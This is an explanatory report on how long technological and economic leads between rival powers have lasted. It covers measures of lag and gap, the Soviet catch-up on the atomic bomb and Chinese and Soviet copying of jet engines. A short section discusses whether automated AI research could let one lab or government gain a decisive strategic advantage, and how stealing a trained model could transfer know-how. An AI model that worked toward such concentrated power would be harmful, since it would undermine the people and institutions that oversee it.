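# How long technological and economic leads between rival powers have lasted

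## What a lead is and how its length is measured

A country leads in a technology or in economic output when it is ahead of every rival. Such leads have seldom lasted. Britain industrialised first, but by 1914 the United States and Germany had overtaken it in industry. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union tested one four years later. Economists, historians and defence analysts have tried to work out how long leads last and what ends them. Some of them now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would break the pattern.

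Much of the disagreement arises because the same lead can be short by one measure and long by another. The simplest measure is the date of first demonstration, such as the first test explosion, flight or working prototype. That date is easy to establish, but an army or industry may not have a version it can use until many years later.

A lead is often longer when measured by fielded quantity, meaning how many units are in service or how much people use them. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo followed 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They separated the adoption lag, which is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, from how intensively the country then uses it. Adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, so the leaders' advantage measured by first use shrank by more than two thirds. But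 intensity of use, counted in units such as telephones or kilowatt-hours, is still only 53% as high in developing economies as in advanced ones.

Quality is harder to observe than either, and for some products it is what matters. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a 0.1% probability of failure is unacceptable for a turbofan, the type of jet engine in modern fighters, if the aircraft has only one engine. A rival may have an engine that runs well on most days and still be far behind.

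The usual measure of a whole economy's lead is its share of world output. Statisticians value output either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels. Prices tend to be lower in poorer countries, so a poorer rival's share is larger at purchasing power parity and the leader's margin over it is smaller. A leader's share can also fall while its economy grows. If a country starts with 40% of world output and grows at 2% a year while everyone else grows at 4%, after 20 years it produces about 50% more than it did, but its share has fallen to about 31%.

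### Time lags and performance gaps

A leader's distance from a rival can be stated as a time lag or a performance gap, whatever the measure. The time lag is how long after the leader the rival reaches the same level. The performance gap is how much better the leader is than the rival on the same date, usually given as a ratio. On a chart with one rising line for each country, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines and the gap is the vertical distance.

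Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, turned the horizontal distance into a standard method. For each technology, country and year, they counted the years since the United States last had the same use per head. Where the American records skip years, they interpolated between the nearest two. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per head as the United States in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The method also works for income. China's output per head in 2000 matched the American level of 1894, a lag of 106 years, while France and Japan were 14 years behind. Lags in years can be compared across electricity, computers and income, which have no common unit. But the method requires the United States to be ahead. It was not ahead in mobile phones in 2002, so many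 countries show a lag of zero.

A little algebra connects the lag to the gap. Suppose that a quantity grows at a steady log rate *g* per year, so that the leader's level at time *t* is X(t) = X(0)e^(gt). (For small rates, the log rate is nearly the same as ordinary percentage growth.) Suppose also that the rival moves along the same path *L* years later. The rival's level today is then X(t − L), and the ratio of leader to rival is

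X(t) / X(t − L) = e^(gL).

At 2% annual growth, roughly the long-run rate for American labour productivity, a 20-year lag means the leader's level is about 1.5 times the follower's (e^(0.02 × 20) = e^0.4). If a quantity doubles every four months, a log growth rate of about 2.08 a year, a lag of only four months means the leader's level is twice the follower's.

| Growth of the quantity | Gap at a 4-month lag | Gap at a 1-year lag | Gap at a 5-year lag |
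|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
| Doubling every 2 years | 1.12 times | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2 times | 8 times | 32,768 times |

The same lag therefore matters more when progress is fast. At 2% a year, a country would have to be about 35 years ahead to be twice as good as its rival, while at the fastest rate in the table four months would be enough. If the ratio between two rivals stays fixed while progress speeds up, the lag between them shrinks, even though the follower has gained nothing in relative terms. The lag can even shrink while the ratio grows, so a claim that a rival is catching up should specify which of the two it means. For example, if a rival cuts its lag from two years to one while the technology's doubling time falls from one year to three months, the leader goes from four times better to sixteen times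 better.

The formula holds only while both sides follow the same path at the same steady rate, and it misleads when the quantity measured is badly chosen. The economist David Weil used the same reasoning to argue that differences in technology must be much smaller than differences in income. He reasoned that if technology accounted for the income gap and grew at 2% a year, India would be using American methods from 100 years earlier, yet Indian producers had computers and mobile phones. Comin and colleagues replied that Weil had considered whether Indians used computers but not how many they used. When they measured use per head, the technology lags were large, often as large as the lags in income.

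### What wears a lead down, and what protects it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first had it to others. Comin and Mestieri (2014) describe it as the result of many separate decisions to adopt it over time. They point out that most companies in most countries do no significant research and instead try to acquire better technologies that already exist. The leader's rivals are usually more ambitious, but they acquire existing technologies through the same channels.

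Rivals can acquire knowledge most easily from published results. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) notes that Iraqi scientists working on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, used specifications from a 1960 report. Trade in machines also spreads knowledge, because buyers can use it without learning it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) recounts that the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with the right touch. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

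Experts also carry knowledge across borders, though not always in the direction that governments fear. After 1991 the United States paid to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. But Carrigan found that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Espionage can save a rival from exploring dead ends, but the rival must still build the industry. The Soviet Union had documents from a spy inside the American bomb project but, by Dennis's account, still needed four years to build the industry they called for.

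The broadest channel is catch-up growth, in which a country behind the frontier grows faster by adopting methods that others have already worked out. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described the advantages of backwardness in 1952, and *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article on military technology, reports that scholars of international relations generally assume that rising states enjoy them. Being behind makes fast growth possible, but many countries have not achieved it. By Comin and colleagues' figures, South Korea cut its income lag behind the United States from 183 years to 34 between 1950 and 2000, and Taiwan cut its lag from 172 years to 24, while Argentina's lag grew from 16 years to 59.

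One thing that slows diffusion is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and that documents or samples do not carry. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". In the 1930s the Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, but builders elsewhere still often failed until one of the group's students joined them. Iran's centrifuge engineers also had ample information, but Carrigan reports that their machines kept destroying themselves until the engineers discovered that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands. A trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more.

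Iran solved that problem by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably some weeks. This fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Tacit knowledge also protects a lead less over time, as manufacturers build the know-how into equipment that anyone can buy. The leader can lose this knowledge too. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if a country stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, developing them again would be closer to reinvention than to copying.

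Scale protects a leader whose income pays for factories that a smaller rival cannot afford. Specialised suppliers also protect a leader, because a rival that understands a product may have nobody to make its parts. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that such barriers and growing complexity now make advanced weapons so hard to imitate that copying no longer saves time or money. Secrecy and law also slow rivals down. In 1946 the United States ended access to its atomic research even for Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) lists export controls and intellectual property law among today's barriers, and the arms trade as a way technology still spreads.

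### The half-life of a gap

To compare how fast different leads erode, it helps to have one number for the speed. The half-life of a gap is the time in which the gap shrinks by half if nothing else changes. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study that models two rival economic blocs, measures gaps in natural logarithms, so that parity is 0 and a fourfold gap is about 1.39. If a gap closes each year in proportion to its size, at rate *k*, then after *t* years it is

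D(t) = D(0)e^(−kt),

and its half-life is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. Sytsma's illustration is a rate of 0.14 a year, which gives a half-life of about five years.

The logarithm of the ratio halves, not the ratio itself. With a five-year half-life, a leader four times as good as its rival today will be twice as good in five years and about 1.4 times as good in ten. Since the log gap equals gL, the time lag has the same half-life as long as the leader grows at a steady rate.

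The arithmetic also implies that a follower closing a fourfold gap at a rate of 0.14 must at first grow about 19 log points a year faster than the leader. Makers of chips or software can sometimes do that, but no national economy sustains anything like it. A half-life of five years may therefore suit a technology but hardly a fourfold difference in income. The formula also doesn't allow for a rival that overtakes the leader, or for a leader that makes new advances as fast as rivals catch up on old ones.

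### Why AI might be different

In the cases above, people did the leader's research, and they spread what they knew by publishing, teaching foreign students and changing employers. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that improve AI with little or no human labour, might change that. A laboratory whose discoveries came from its own machines would have fewer people who could take its knowledge elsewhere, and its better systems might also be better at producing the next ones, making its lead self-reinforcing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which full automation arrives by the end of 2027, and expects the rapid gains that follow to raise the risk that one government or laboratory attains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined that term in 2014 as superiority great enough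 for complete world domination. Sytsma also sets out the opposing view, that rivals can still invest and imitate, and that the only real uncertainty is how quickly they close the gap. Theft might even become more valuable. The Soviet Union stole blueprints but still had to work out the practice for itself, whereas a rival that copied the file containing a trained AI system, and had the computers to run it, would get much of the know-how as well.

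## How long the American nuclear lead lasted

The United States tested the first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 49 months. Britain followed in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, about 7, 15 and 19 years after the first American test.

British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, yet Britain took three years longer than the Soviet Union to test its own. Stalin ordered an all-out effort within weeks of Hiroshima, whereas the British government decided to build a bomb only in January 1947 and spent far less on it. A lag counted from the leader's first test therefore includes any years before the rival seriously began.

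The American nuclear lead is usually said to have lasted 49 months, but by other measures it lasted anywhere from nine months to more than three decades.

### Hydrogen bombs

The bombs of 1945 released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium and plutonium. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, also fuses light atoms, which lets designers make it far more powerful. The United States first tested a thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. It yielded 10.4 megatons, equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT and about 500 times as much as an early fission bomb.

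Writers disagree about when the Soviet Union matched the American hydrogen bomb of 1952. On 12 August 1953 it exploded a device with layers of fusion fuel around a fission core. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) credits both countries with hydrogen bombs by 1953, which makes the lag nine months. It also describes these bombs as roughly 1,000 times more powerful than fission weapons, but the Soviet device yielded only about 400 kilotons, some twenty times as much as the 1949 Soviet bomb, and most of its energy came from fission. On a stricter definition, the Soviet Union caught up on 22 November 1955, when it dropped a two-stage bomb. Like the American device of 1952, this bomb used radiation from a fission explosion to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. That makes the lag almost 37 months.

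There is a case for the earlier date, though, because the American device of 1952 was refrigerated, weighed more than 70 tons and could not be carried by any aircraft, while the Soviet design of 1953 was small enough for a bomber. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, the kind an air force could use, on 1 March 1954, 21 months before the Soviet two-stage bomb. Whichever pair of tests one compares, the Soviet Union followed faster than it had with the fission bomb.

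### Warhead numbers

The lead in numbers lasted much longer. The American figures in the table below are official. Those through 1961 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and later ones from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, two specialists on nuclear arsenals, as they appear in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* from CNDP, an Indian coalition for nuclear disarmament. The last column gives the Soviet time lag, interpolated where necessary.

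| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) | American to Soviet ratio | Time lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | – | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | – | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | – | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 4 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 | 6 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 | 6 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 | 11 |
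| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 1977 | 25,542 | 23,044 | 1.1 | 16 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 | 0.96 | 16 |

The Soviet stockpile passed the American one in 1978, 33 years after the first American bomb and 29 years after the American monopoly ended. The American lead was largest around 1965, at about 25,000 warheads. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead during the buildup at 6 to 10 years, which agrees with the middle rows of the table.

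The American lead shrank as a ratio of warheads but grew as a time lag. By 1978 the Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States, but it was only reaching a level that the United States had first reached 16 years earlier. This happened because the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and then shrank. The United States therefore lost its numerical lead partly because it had stopped competing for it. The lead also did not decline with a constant half-life. Measured as the logarithm of the ratio, the gap hardly changed between 1955 and 1960, while both sides were building fast. It then halved in about seven years, and halved again in about five.

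Warhead counts treat a small artillery shell and a city-destroying bomb as equal. Measured by total explosive power, the United States seems to have lost its lead earlier than it did by warhead count. Its total yield peaked in 1960, and the National Academy of Sciences describes it as declining from the mid-1960s and staying well below the Soviet total. The American lead lasted longer in long-range warheads, which each side could fire at the other's territory. Unclassified American estimates still had the United States ahead at the start of 1981, by about 9,000 to 7,000.

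The year the Soviet stockpile caught up with the American one is also uncertain. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) relies on officials' statements and American assessments, because Russia has released very little about its stockpile. The Soviet peak of 45,000 warheads in 1986 is a firmer figure, which Russia's atomic energy minister disclosed in 1993. The Soviet total in the paper rises by 1,766 in 1985 and then by 5,803 in 1986, and an arsenal is unlikely to have grown so unevenly. If the estimates for earlier years are too low, the Soviet Union drew level somewhat before 1978.

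### What the Soviet project stole and what it had to build

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the American project. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that another, Oscar Seborer, passed on design information between 1944 and 1946. The device the Soviet Union exploded in 1949 was close to a copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

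David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard account of the Soviet project. According to a summary of the book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the work, could not tell his colleagues that the country had spies in the American project. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists investigated them for themselves. The leadership was slower to act on what the spies sent. Even when the first American test was imminent, Stalin and his ministers felt no urgency. One KGB officer's explanation was that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, doubted the intelligence.

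Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet project are between one and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, told the interviewer in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same range for Fuchs alone in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. These judgments can't be tested, but Flerov had a motive to play down the spies' role and Dean had none, so their agreement gives the range some support. On these figures, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without espionage, and the monopoly would have lasted five or six years.

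Flerov added that Soviet industry had to supply the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made from uranium in a reactor. Even a small reactor of the 1940s needed tens of tons of uranium.

Uranium was the Soviet Union's greatest difficulty. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes an American near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium. Britain and the United States set up a joint trust that took control of sources in other countries, and they restricted exports of any equipment that could help to process uranium. The Soviet Union got round these obstacles by putting more effort into poorer ore, often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. By 1946 it was mining deposits in the Urals, and it took more ore from Czechoslovakia and from Saxony, in its zone of Germany. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made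 uranium metal for the Third Reich, went to the Soviet Union in 1945 with six colleagues, and by the next year they were producing uranium at Elektrostal, east of Moscow. A chemical works at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany supplied very pure calcium, which is used to separate the metal from its ore. In January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year.

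The stolen documents seem to have done little to shorten the time between the first Soviet reactor and the first Soviet bomb. The first American reactor started in December 1942, 31 months before the New Mexico test, and the first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, 32 months before the Soviet test. The Soviet Union had worse ore and a war-damaged economy, so the spies may have kept the interval from being longer. But they probably saved more time before 1946, when Soviet physicists were choosing what to build.

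### The forecast of 1953

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. In October 1946 analysts thought that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could do so before 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible, though the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* describes a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". The CIA circulated the same forecast again on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury remarks that the projections had become more precise but less accurate.

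The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) contrasted the first Soviet atomic explosion with the joint intelligence committee's estimate of July 1949, which had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

The American analysts' largest mistake was about uranium. They trusted pre-war geological surveys, had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Urals, and believed that export controls were working. British intelligence shared their view of Soviet ore and forecast a bomb by January 1951. The American analysts did hear about the calcium from Bitterfeld, and calculated from it that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 summary, they inferred that it was building two plutonium reactors. They then rejected this inference because known Soviet reserves could not support a project of that size.

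Steury blames the wrong forecasts of the first Soviet bomb on the use of American experience as a yardstick, which made no allowance for espionage, German scientists, information published after the war, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. The June 1947 summary suggests that the yardstick was better than he allows. Its worst case assumed that the Soviet Union had just started a small reactor and would proceed at the American pace, which gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a bomb. The reactor had in fact started in December 1946, about half a year earlier than the analysts supposed. Counting from that date at the American pace gives July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. The forecasts became badly wrong only when the analysts added delays for shortages of ore and equipment.

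Those later estimates show how a leader can misjudge its own lead. Soviet secrecy was nearly complete, and by March 1948 CIA field officers reported that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts relied instead on what they knew about the obstacles facing the Soviet project, and knew little about how it was overcoming them.

### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

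For four years the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities without risking nuclear retaliation. It did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to give up its bomb project. During the monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, and from June 1948 to May 1949 it blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

One reason is that the arsenal was small. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, by the official count. Their average yield was 20 to 25 kilotons. The entire 1949 stockpile had a yield of 4.2 megatons, less than a third that of a single bomb the United States tested in March 1954. A trained crew also needed about two days to assemble each early bomb before an aircraft could carry it.

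The ability to deliver the bombs was just as limited. In mid-1948 the United States had only about thirty bombers that could drop them, all propeller-driven B-29s that would have had to fly from overseas bases against jet fighters. The crews also lacked a reliable list of targets. The analysts who believed that the Soviet Union had only a pilot reactor could hardly have located the plants that were making its plutonium.

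The Soviet army offset the American nuclear advantage, since American planners expected it to overrun much of western Europe in a war even if the United States bombed the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill about 2.7 million people, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Europe.

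Political restraint also mattered, though how much is harder to judge because the military obstacles were so large. President Truman kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission and in July 1948 refused the armed forces' request to take them over. The American public had just been through one war, and the next would have been fought on the territory of European allies. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the West was not inclined to use its temporary lead for risky expansion, let alone preventive war.

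Some people at the time thought the United States should use its nuclear lead against the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. Their case is stronger for threats, which might have worked without any bombs being dropped. There is also an answer to the objection that the United States had too few bombs. It built only 4 in 1947, but 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. A government that had given production the highest priority in 1945 would have had a much larger arsenal well before the first Soviet test.

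But to preserve its monopoly by threats, the United States would have had to force the Soviet Union to accept inspectors or an occupation, because nobody outside knew where the work on the bomb was going on. That would have been harder than winning a concession, and Stalin showed little sign of yielding to pressure short of war. He blockaded Berlin when only the United States had the bomb, and lifted the blockade eleven months later, after an airlift had defeated it. Hiroshima had already turned a slow Soviet project into a crash programme, and open threats would probably have given him more reason to hurry.

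The United States was in a stronger position just after its nuclear monopoly ended than during it. In 1953 it had 1,169 warheads, against an estimated 120 for the Soviet Union. The early 1950s might therefore have been a better opportunity to use its lead than 1948. But by then the Soviet Union could have dropped atomic bombs on London or Paris, and Truman and Eisenhower both declined to run that risk. Forecasts of a Soviet bomb in 1953 probably made it easier to wait in 1948, because officials who believed them had no reason to think time was short.

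The lead may still have been valuable. The United States demobilised most of its army after 1945, yet the Soviet army did not advance into western Europe. The bomb may have deterred Stalin, or he may have had no plan to advance, and the outcome would be the same either way. CIA analysts at the time believed the second explanation, judging that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West.

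### Later projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer and failed more often than early ones, though they should have become quicker if knowledge of the bomb spread steadily. Seven countries launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten have done so since, and only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea got a bomb, after about 17 years on average. Six others had failed when Hymans wrote, and of those only Iraq had made much progress before it gave up. He left the outcome of Iran's project open.

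His figures measure each project from its launch, so a late start does not make a country look slow. This makes them a better guide to difficulty than the dates of first tests. China, for example, tested its first bomb 19 years after the United States, but its project took only about half that long.

Hymans attributes the change to management. He argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that building a bomb has become technically easier, while running the project remains extremely hard. His main explanation, according to the Center for Global Security Research (2015), is that rulers in developing countries interfere with their scientists and technicians, undermining the autonomy and professional spirit the work depends on. This fits the evidence on tacit knowledge. A team has to find its own faults, as Iran's centrifuge engineers did, and people who fear their superiors are likely to hide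 faults.

The Soviet project doesn't fit this view well, because Beria's secret police ran it. A narrower version may still hold. Kurchatov gave his physicists ideas and then let them do independent research, so they may have had more professional freedom than the political system usually allowed. But it is also possible that a large group of excellent scientists can succeed under a bad regime where a small group cannot.

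Other causes changed at the same time. The countries best able to build a bomb tended to try first, so the later group began with less industry and fewer physicists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and suppliers of nuclear equipment tightened their controls after India's test in 1974. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The later group had only three successes, too few to tell how much of their 17-year average was due to management and how much to these other causes. Still, the difference between seven successes in seven attempts and three in ten is hard to dismiss as chance.

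### How far one case can be taken

The later projects Hymans studied are a reason not to treat four years as the typical length of a nuclear lead. The Soviet Union had first-rate physicists, a government willing to spend almost anything, control of much of central Europe's uranium, and agents at Los Alamos. Most of the countries that have tried to build a bomb since had none of these. The bomb is also only one of several technology races in Bostrom's table.

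The Soviet test of 1949 disproved the claim that secrecy and control of the best raw materials are enough to hold back a determined great power for a decade, because the United States had both. We cannot tell from this one case how much each cause contributed to the Soviet success. If Fuchs had been caught in 1944, the Soviet Union would still have known that a bomb was possible and would still have had Riehl's uranium. The estimates that espionage saved one to two years are informed guesses, because nobody could observe how long the work would have taken without it.

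The United States also needed years to build bombs in quantity. Three years after its first test it had only 50, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb a year later. The American monopoly therefore ended before the country had a large arsenal with which to exploit it. A leader that could copy its technology at once, as is possible with software, would not face that delay, so the American record is a poor guide to what such a leader could do in four years.

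## Why jet engines were copied quickly in the 1940s and slowly since

In September 1946, Clement Attlee's government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union. The most important was the Nene, then one of the most powerful in the world. Britain wanted to trade with Moscow and no longer treated the Nene as secret. *Powering Proliferation*, a think-tank study of the engine trade by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, points out that captured German technology had given the Soviet industry its foundation. Two Soviet fighters had flown on German-type engines in April 1946, but those engines had less than half the Nene's thrust and wore out within a few dozen hours.

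Rolls-Royce had shipped the Soviet Union a few dozen Nene and smaller Derwent jet engines by the end of 1947. It did not license the Soviets to make them, but Vladimir Klimov's design bureau took the engines apart, measured them and had a copy of the Nene, the RD-45, in production in 1948. The MiG-15 fighter prototype flew with an imported Nene on 30 December 1947, and the first production aircraft flew a year later. Klimov then developed the RD-45 into the VK-1, which had about a fifth more thrust and powered an improved MiG-15 from 1950.

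MiG-15s first fought over Korea on 1 November 1950. They were faster than any American aircraft there until the F-86 Sabre arrived in December. On 9 November a US Navy Panther shot one down. Both aircraft used the Nene engine design, which Pratt & Whitney made under licence for the Panther.

The Nene first ran in October 1944, about four years before Soviet series production began, a lag much the same as for the atomic bomb. Copying took about two years from the arrival of the samples. There was no lag in getting fighters with the engine into service, because Soviet squadrons had the MiG-15 in 1949 and Britain's own first Nene fighter, the naval Attacker, entered service in 1951.

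The Nene was simple by later standards, with a single large wheel to compress the air and turbine blades of solid metal. Rolls-Royce, which already had other jet engines to build on, designed the Nene and ran the first one in about six months. The hardest part to copy was probably the nickel alloy of the blades, which had to stay strong when hot. Soviet chemists had whole engines to analyse, so they hardly needed the metal filings that Soviet visitors to the factory are said to have picked up on soft-soled shoes.

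By 1956 China, then one of the world's poorest countries, was making the VK-1, a descendant of the Nene, at a factory in Shenyang. The Soviet Union supplied drawings, tools and advisers.

### What a modern engine demands

Every jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas turn a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same weight, so designers have kept raising the temperature. The gas entered the Nene's turbine at a little under 900°C. In the newest fighter engines it is probably above 1,600°C, hot enough to melt unprotected blades.

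Metal normally freezes into many small crystals, or grains. A spinning turbine pulls on each blade with a force of several tonnes, and a hot blade under that load slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between grains. A single-crystal blade has no such boundaries. To make one, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould on a chilled plate and lowers the mould very slowly out of the furnace, so the metal freezes from the bottom up. A corkscrew-shaped passage near the bottom lets only one crystal through, and that crystal grows until it fills the mould. If a stray grain forms, the foundry usually has to scrap the blade.

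The blade must also be hollow. The foundry casts it around a ceramic core shaped like the air passages, then dissolves the core. In flight, cooler air from the compressor flows through the passages and out of rows of tiny holes, forming a protective film over the blade. A ceramic coating a fraction of a millimetre thick keeps out more of the heat. It has to stay attached every time the pilot opens the throttle, although the coating and the metal expand at different rates.

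A jet engine can reach full thrust on a test stand and still be a poor engine if it wears out quickly. Mechanics remove military engines for overhaul after a set number of hours. Holderness and colleagues, using evidence up to 2022, estimate that Chinese engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. If a fighter flew 200 hours a year, an engine with a 4,000-hour life would last 20 years, and one with a 1,000-hour life would last five. An air force with the shorter-lived engines could fly the same missions, but it would need four times as many engines over the life of the aircraft.

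### Why a sample does not reveal the process

A laboratory with a captured blade can find out what the blade is made of, how its crystal is oriented and how wide its cooling holes are. It can't tell how fast the foundry lowered the mould, how steeply the temperature fell along it, what held the core in place, which furnaces the finished blade went into and for how long, or which blades the maker rejected. A foundry has to learn these things by trial, so they are tacit knowledge until somebody writes them down.

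Stolen documents are more useful than a sample, but they also leave gaps. Mauro Gilli, a researcher on military technology, told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat in 2019 that stolen designs may be out of date, may omit production procedures and may contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. He listed mistakes that can wreck a modern weapon, including casting a turbine blade with impurities, making cooling holes of slightly uneven width and rinsing new welds with the wrong water. Components can also fail in combination, as when a part that resists corrosion on its own corrodes next to a part made of another metal.

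Copying is also slow because durability takes a long time to test. A fault that appears after 800 hours of running takes about a month of non-stop testing to find, and engineers must restart the count after each repair. They can shorten the test by running the engine harder than a pilot would, but then they have to know which kind of wear they are imitating.

China has had access to foreign engine secrets and machine tools, but it lacks this experience. In 2022 an American court convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer, of conspiring to steal turbine secrets from GE, the American engine maker, FlightGlobal reports. Chinese firms could not make the most complex machine tools, but they could buy them from Germany, Japan and Italy. Holderness and colleagues conclude that China had still not built a self-sufficient industry with the stolen information. They cite David Markov, an American defence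 analyst, who blames the lack of apprenticeships and of decades of specialised work.

### The WS-10 and the WS-15

China's experience with an engine it obtained legally is the best evidence that information was not enough. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a military jet engine. The plan allowed China about ten years to start production. Holderness and colleagues put the actual time at 30 years, though their date for the first home-made engines, 2013, implies 37. Politics and money must have caused some of the delay, since China in the late 1970s was only beginning to recover from the Cultural Revolution.

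After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Western governments restricted arms sales and China turned to Russia. From 1992 Russia provided Su-27 fighters, a licence to build the airframe, entire assembly lines and engineers to advise in the factories. Chinese engineers drew on the aircraft's AL-31 engine to develop their own, the WS-10. They used the Russian engine's maintenance and technical documents, according to the defence news site 19FortyFive. Holderness and colleagues report that in 2017 Chinese analysts argued that the industry had fallen behind its competitors by imitating finished products instead of building up knowledge step by step.

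The WS-10 eventually worked, and by September 2025 it was in widespread frontline service, according to FlightGlobal. The J-10, J-16 and J-20 fighters have all moved to Chinese engines. Carrier aircraft were among the last to change, because their engines must withstand catapult launches, hard landings and salt air. Just before the Zhuhai air show of December 2026, photographs showed a J-15T carrier fighter in naval markings with two WS-10s, according to UA.News' *China reportedly fits J-15T fighters with domestic WS-10 engines*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

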